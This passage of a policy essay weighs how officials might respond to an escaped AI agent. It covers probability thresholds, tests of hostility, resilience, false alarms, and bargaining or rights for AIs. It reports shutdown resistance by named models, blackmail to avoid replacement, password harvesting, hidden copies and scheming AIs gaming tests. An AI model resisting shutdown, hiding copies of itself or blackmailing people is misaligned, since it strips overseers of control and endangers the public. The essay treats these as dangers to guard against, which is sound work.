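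Waiting can also make the other options worse. If the AI spread so far during those six months that isolation would prevent only 10% of the damage instead of 30%, isolating it would be worthwhile only if officials put the chance that it was hostile above 11%. They would then have good reason to keep watching, but only because they had missed the chance to act effectively at low cost.

### Observations that would tell more

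An observation is informative if hostile and non-hostile AIs would probably produce different results. The best observations are hard for a hostile AI to fake without giving up something it needs.

One easy test is to tell the AI to stop. In the shutdown experiments, most of the resistance from GPT-5 and o3 disappeared once somebody clearly told them to comply, so an agent that is still running may never have received a clear order. Officials could post a signed instruction where the agent is likely to read it, then check whether activity on its known servers stops. Suppose that 90% of non-hostile AIs would stop and 30% of hostile ones would pretend to. A 5% estimate that the AI is hostile would then fall to 1.7% if it stopped and rise to 27% if it didn't. In the worked example, this test alone could settle whether to watch the AI or isolate it, which six months of silence could barely do.

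Officials would learn more from finding a hidden copy than from finding none. If 20% of hostile AIs and 1% of others left a hidden copy that investigators could find, discovering one would raise the estimated probability that the AI is hostile from 5% to 51%. Finding none would lower it only to about 4%. A hidden copy wouldn't prove hostility, because an AI with a benign aim might hide one too.

Investigators could also plant a decoy, such as a password to a bank's systems, and see whether the AI uses it. This works badly against an AI that recognises tests. It also catches AIs that aren't hostile. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, collected passwords but weren't trying to hurt anyone. A decoy useful only for hurting people would better separate hostile AIs from the rest. An agent seeking more computing power has no reason to touch a ventilator's controls, although it might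 still look at them out of thoroughness.

An agent's written reasoning would be more useful than any of these. In July, investigators used it to tell whether the agent was interested in the test's scorer or in Hugging Face's users, which nobody could have done from the outside. But an agent on a stranger's server may keep no records, or keep them where only it can read them. Governments could require developers to preserve an agent's records up to the moment it escapes, so that investigators could at least see what it was working on when it left.

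### Precaution, proportion and resilience

People who favour precaution would treat an escaped AI as dangerous until somebody shows that it isn't. Bengio and colleagues apply this principle to building advanced AI, where the cautious step is to wait. In the worked example, it justifies a shutdown on slight suspicion if L is enormous and the shutdown works. But a wide shutdown could also do extreme harm, so officials can't decide from precaution alone which of the two possible disasters to guard against. Suppose the shutdown has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs 100,000, for example by cutting off food and medicine for too long. That adds 1,000 to its expected cost and, at L = 100,000, raises the threshold for ordering it from 0.65% to 2.3%.

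Others would start with proportionate steps that officials can undo, then go further only if the evidence gets worse. Officials can reconnect a server that turns out to be harmless, and an engineer can save an AI's weights before stopping it, but nobody can bring back a patient who died because a hospital lost its network. For AI agents dealing with others who have a different idea of what is fair, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly recommends gradual, balanced incentives. These should resist exploitation but avoid a "grim trigger", a rule under which one breach ends all cooperation for good. However, a capable AI may use each gradual step to prepare for the next. Gradual steps suit an agent that spreads slowly much better than one that doubles its computing power every ten hours.

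A resilient society could more easily survive whatever the AI does, even without knowing its aims. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prepare to avoid disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whatever course its development takes. They model their strategy on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They want to strengthen the systems on which American AI depends, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options as possible open for later leaders. They don't intend the strategy to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

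The strategy is about conflict between states, and only part of it applies to an escaped AI. A hospital's spare generator works whether a foreign army, an escaped AI or a storm caused the power cut. But data centres built to survive an enemy attack might also survive an attempt to switch them off, which would help an AI hiding in one. Governments would need data centres that are hard for outsiders to disable but easy for authorised people to disconnect.

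In the worked example, resilience changes the choice between responses as well as their cost. If backups halved the cost of a shutdown to 200, the threshold for ordering one would fall from 65% to about 32%. If they also cut a hostile AI's damage by a quarter, the threshold would be about 42%, because a shutdown would prevent less damage. Governments have to pay for backups before any AI escapes, and the emergency may never come. The spending is easier to justify for measures that also help in floods and ordinary cyberattacks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for treating resilience and risk management as central to competing in AI, which might also persuade governments that worry little about escapes.

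If the AI is running abroad, a response that looks proportionate at home could look like an attack to the country that owns the servers. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues against a proposal for great powers to enforce controls on AI by threatening to attack each other, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. That advice is about rival states, but a government would run much less risk of war by asking a neighbour to disconnect a server than by bombing the server.

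### False alarms and provocation

Any rule for responding to escaped AIs will apply to many alarms, most of which may come to nothing. Suppose that one alarm in 200 involves a hostile AI, that L is 100,000 and that the few helpful AIs make no difference. Over 200 alarms, shutting down every time would cost 80,000 and let through 10,000 of damage, for a total of 90,000. Isolating every time would cost 2,000 and let through 70,000, for a total of 72,000. These totals leave out the possibility that after three needless blackouts, power companies might refuse to take part in a fourth.

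A harsh response might also provoke an AI that would otherwise have stayed harmless. Suppose isolation led 2% of non-hostile AIs to fight back and do as much damage as a hostile one. In the original example, the probability of hostility needed to justify isolation would rise from 3.7% to about 8%. A failed attempt at isolation would be worse still, because the AI would then know that people were trying to stop it.

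The experiments give mixed evidence on whether threatening an AI provokes it, because models responded to the threat of replacement with blackmail in one scenario and accepted it in another. An ordinary agent still working on an old task probably won't fight back if officials give it a clear order. Resistance is a greater concern with an AI that has lasting goals and is strong enough to resist but not strong enough to be secure. With such an AI, officials might do better to prepare quietly and cut off all its known servers at once. But they couldn't first test how it responds to an order without warning it.

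### Bargaining with an AI

An AI that attacks because it expects people to attack might stop if it had something to gain from peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Companies already have these rights, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

They begin with a simple game between people and an AI with different goals. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, so two of the three responses in the worked example would count. Higher numbers are better for the side that gets them:

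| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have done better if neither had. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can.

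Promising not to delete the AI may not help either. Both sides will prefer an arrangement where the AI obeys and people keep most of what it produces only if the AI gets more than the 1,000 it could win by fighting and people get more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving it alone. They therefore need more than 4,000 to share. A total of 5,000 is enough, but with 3,999 the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma that no such promise could end. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people would lose money by keeping it.

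Trade is different because both sides gain. For example, people might give an AI computing time in return for a new vaccine. A court can enforce that kind of contract, but the two sides can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war could ignore the courts. Suppose each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each will have gained 5,001, more than either could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace can then be the best choice for both.

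The calculation leaves out the possibility that future gains are worth less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace paid better, but it can change the answer completely. If each exchange is worth d times as much as the one before, the total can never exceed

3 ÷ (1 − d)

For the total to reach 5,000, d must be at least 0.9994. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the last, the total would never pass 3,000, no matter how long the two sides traded. An AI that expected its owner to replace it within months would discount the future much more than that. Larger gains from trade would help, but a contract alone may not give the AI enough reason to wait.

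The model also assumes that an attack cancels whatever the attacker earned before it. In practice, an AI could trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on computers and weapons, and attack once it was strong enough. To guard against this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a duty to report how the AI uses its computing power. They would forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight. They would also give it no right to copy itself and no right to comprehensive privacy. Penalties would depend on how much closer a breach brought the AI to being ungovernable, since the breach might do no immediate harm.

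Even without trade, two sides that expect a costly war have something to bargain over. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any settlement that gives each of them more than that. This range of settlements disappears if the AI is sure to win at little cost. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain such an AI, and they think a very weak one poses too little danger for rights to matter much. They propose rights for AIs between these extremes. They argue that these AIs might keep trading with people even after becoming better than them at every task, because an AI busy with something very valuable could gain by paying people to do the rest.

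None of this would help much in the first week after an escape, because legislatures can't rewrite property law that quickly. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, partly because giving up some control over a weak AI would show a stronger one that people meant to cooperate. Even after the law changed, an AI that had left its owner and copied itself would already have broken the rules, and officials would have to decide whether to offer it a way back.

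A small, immediate deal might be more practical. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that work against people but have little chance of taking over. Because its other options are poor, such an AI might accept payment for admitting what it was doing and helping people guard against more dangerous successors. A summary of the paper adds that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse. Similarly, an escaped agent is more likely to bargain while it depends on a few rented servers.

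The main obstacle to a deal is that the AI may not believe the offer. People control much of what an AI sees, and Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* gives this as one reason not to lie to it if they want their promises to be believed later. An escaped AI might be easier to convince than one in a laboratory, because it can read the news for itself and faking the whole internet would be very hard. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals in which each side can soon verify that the other has done its part, instead of long-term promises. For example, officials could give the AI a fixed amount of computing time for each copy of itself whose location it disclosed.

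An offer could also serve as a test. One reader of *Making deals with early schemers* suggests treating acceptance as evidence that an AI was scheming, while another notes that an AI might be unable to prove its misalignment to sceptics. Acceptance is harder to interpret with an escaped AI. A benign AI might give up its copies because officials asked, and a hostile AI might give up all but one. Refusal wouldn't prove hostility either, since the AI might suspect a trap, so its answer matters less than what it hands over.

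Offers can be worthwhile even if they usually fail. In the worked example, with isolation in place and a 5% chance of hostility, an offer that persuaded one hostile AI in ten to stop would save 3.5 billion dollars on average (0.05 × 0.10 × 700). But if governments pay AIs that escape, other AIs have a reason to escape too. Paying AIs that report their own misalignment before escaping would avoid this problem, so governments and companies should offer them better terms than an escaped AI could get.

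### Whether to leave a helpful AI running

If officials knew that the AI in the worked example was helpful, they would leave it alone, since isolating it would turn a gain of 5 into a loss of 15. But if there is still a 5% chance that the AI is hostile, watching it is better than isolating it only when the chance that it is helpful exceeds 50%. A low chance of hostility isn't enough to justify watching, because the AI may well be harmless rather than helpful, and officials wouldn't lose any benefit by isolating a harmless AI.

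Good results so far don't prove that an AI has a good aim, but people may still want to keep the service it provides. Officials could often do so without keeping the AI in charge of it. Suppose an escaped agent sends accurate flood warnings to a town. Engineers could copy its method into a system they control, run the two side by side through a few storms, and then stop the agent. The handover would also give engineers evidence about the agent's aim. An agent that only wants the town to be safe has no obvious reason to object once the replacement works, whereas one that wants influence over the town does. An agent might still object in good faith if it thought the replacement was worse, in which case the engineers could examine its reasons.

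Some developers' rules imply that a well-behaved escaped model wouldn't be providing the service at all. If a copy of Claude knew it was stolen and kept working, it would already be departing from the character that Anthropic's constitution describes, even if its work was useful.

The case for leaving an AI running is weaker if it controls a town's floodgates than if it only sends flood warnings. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for a future in which people and advanced AI coexist and people keep meaningful agency. For the town, that would mean it could still manage without the AI, even if the AI did the job better every year.

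Stopping a helpful AI may be wrong in some emergencies. If it were holding back a flood and nobody else could, officials should let it finish and use the time to train people to take over. They should also give it no more access than the job requires. If it runs the floodgates well, they have some reason to trust it with floodgates, but little reason to give it access to the hospital's network too.
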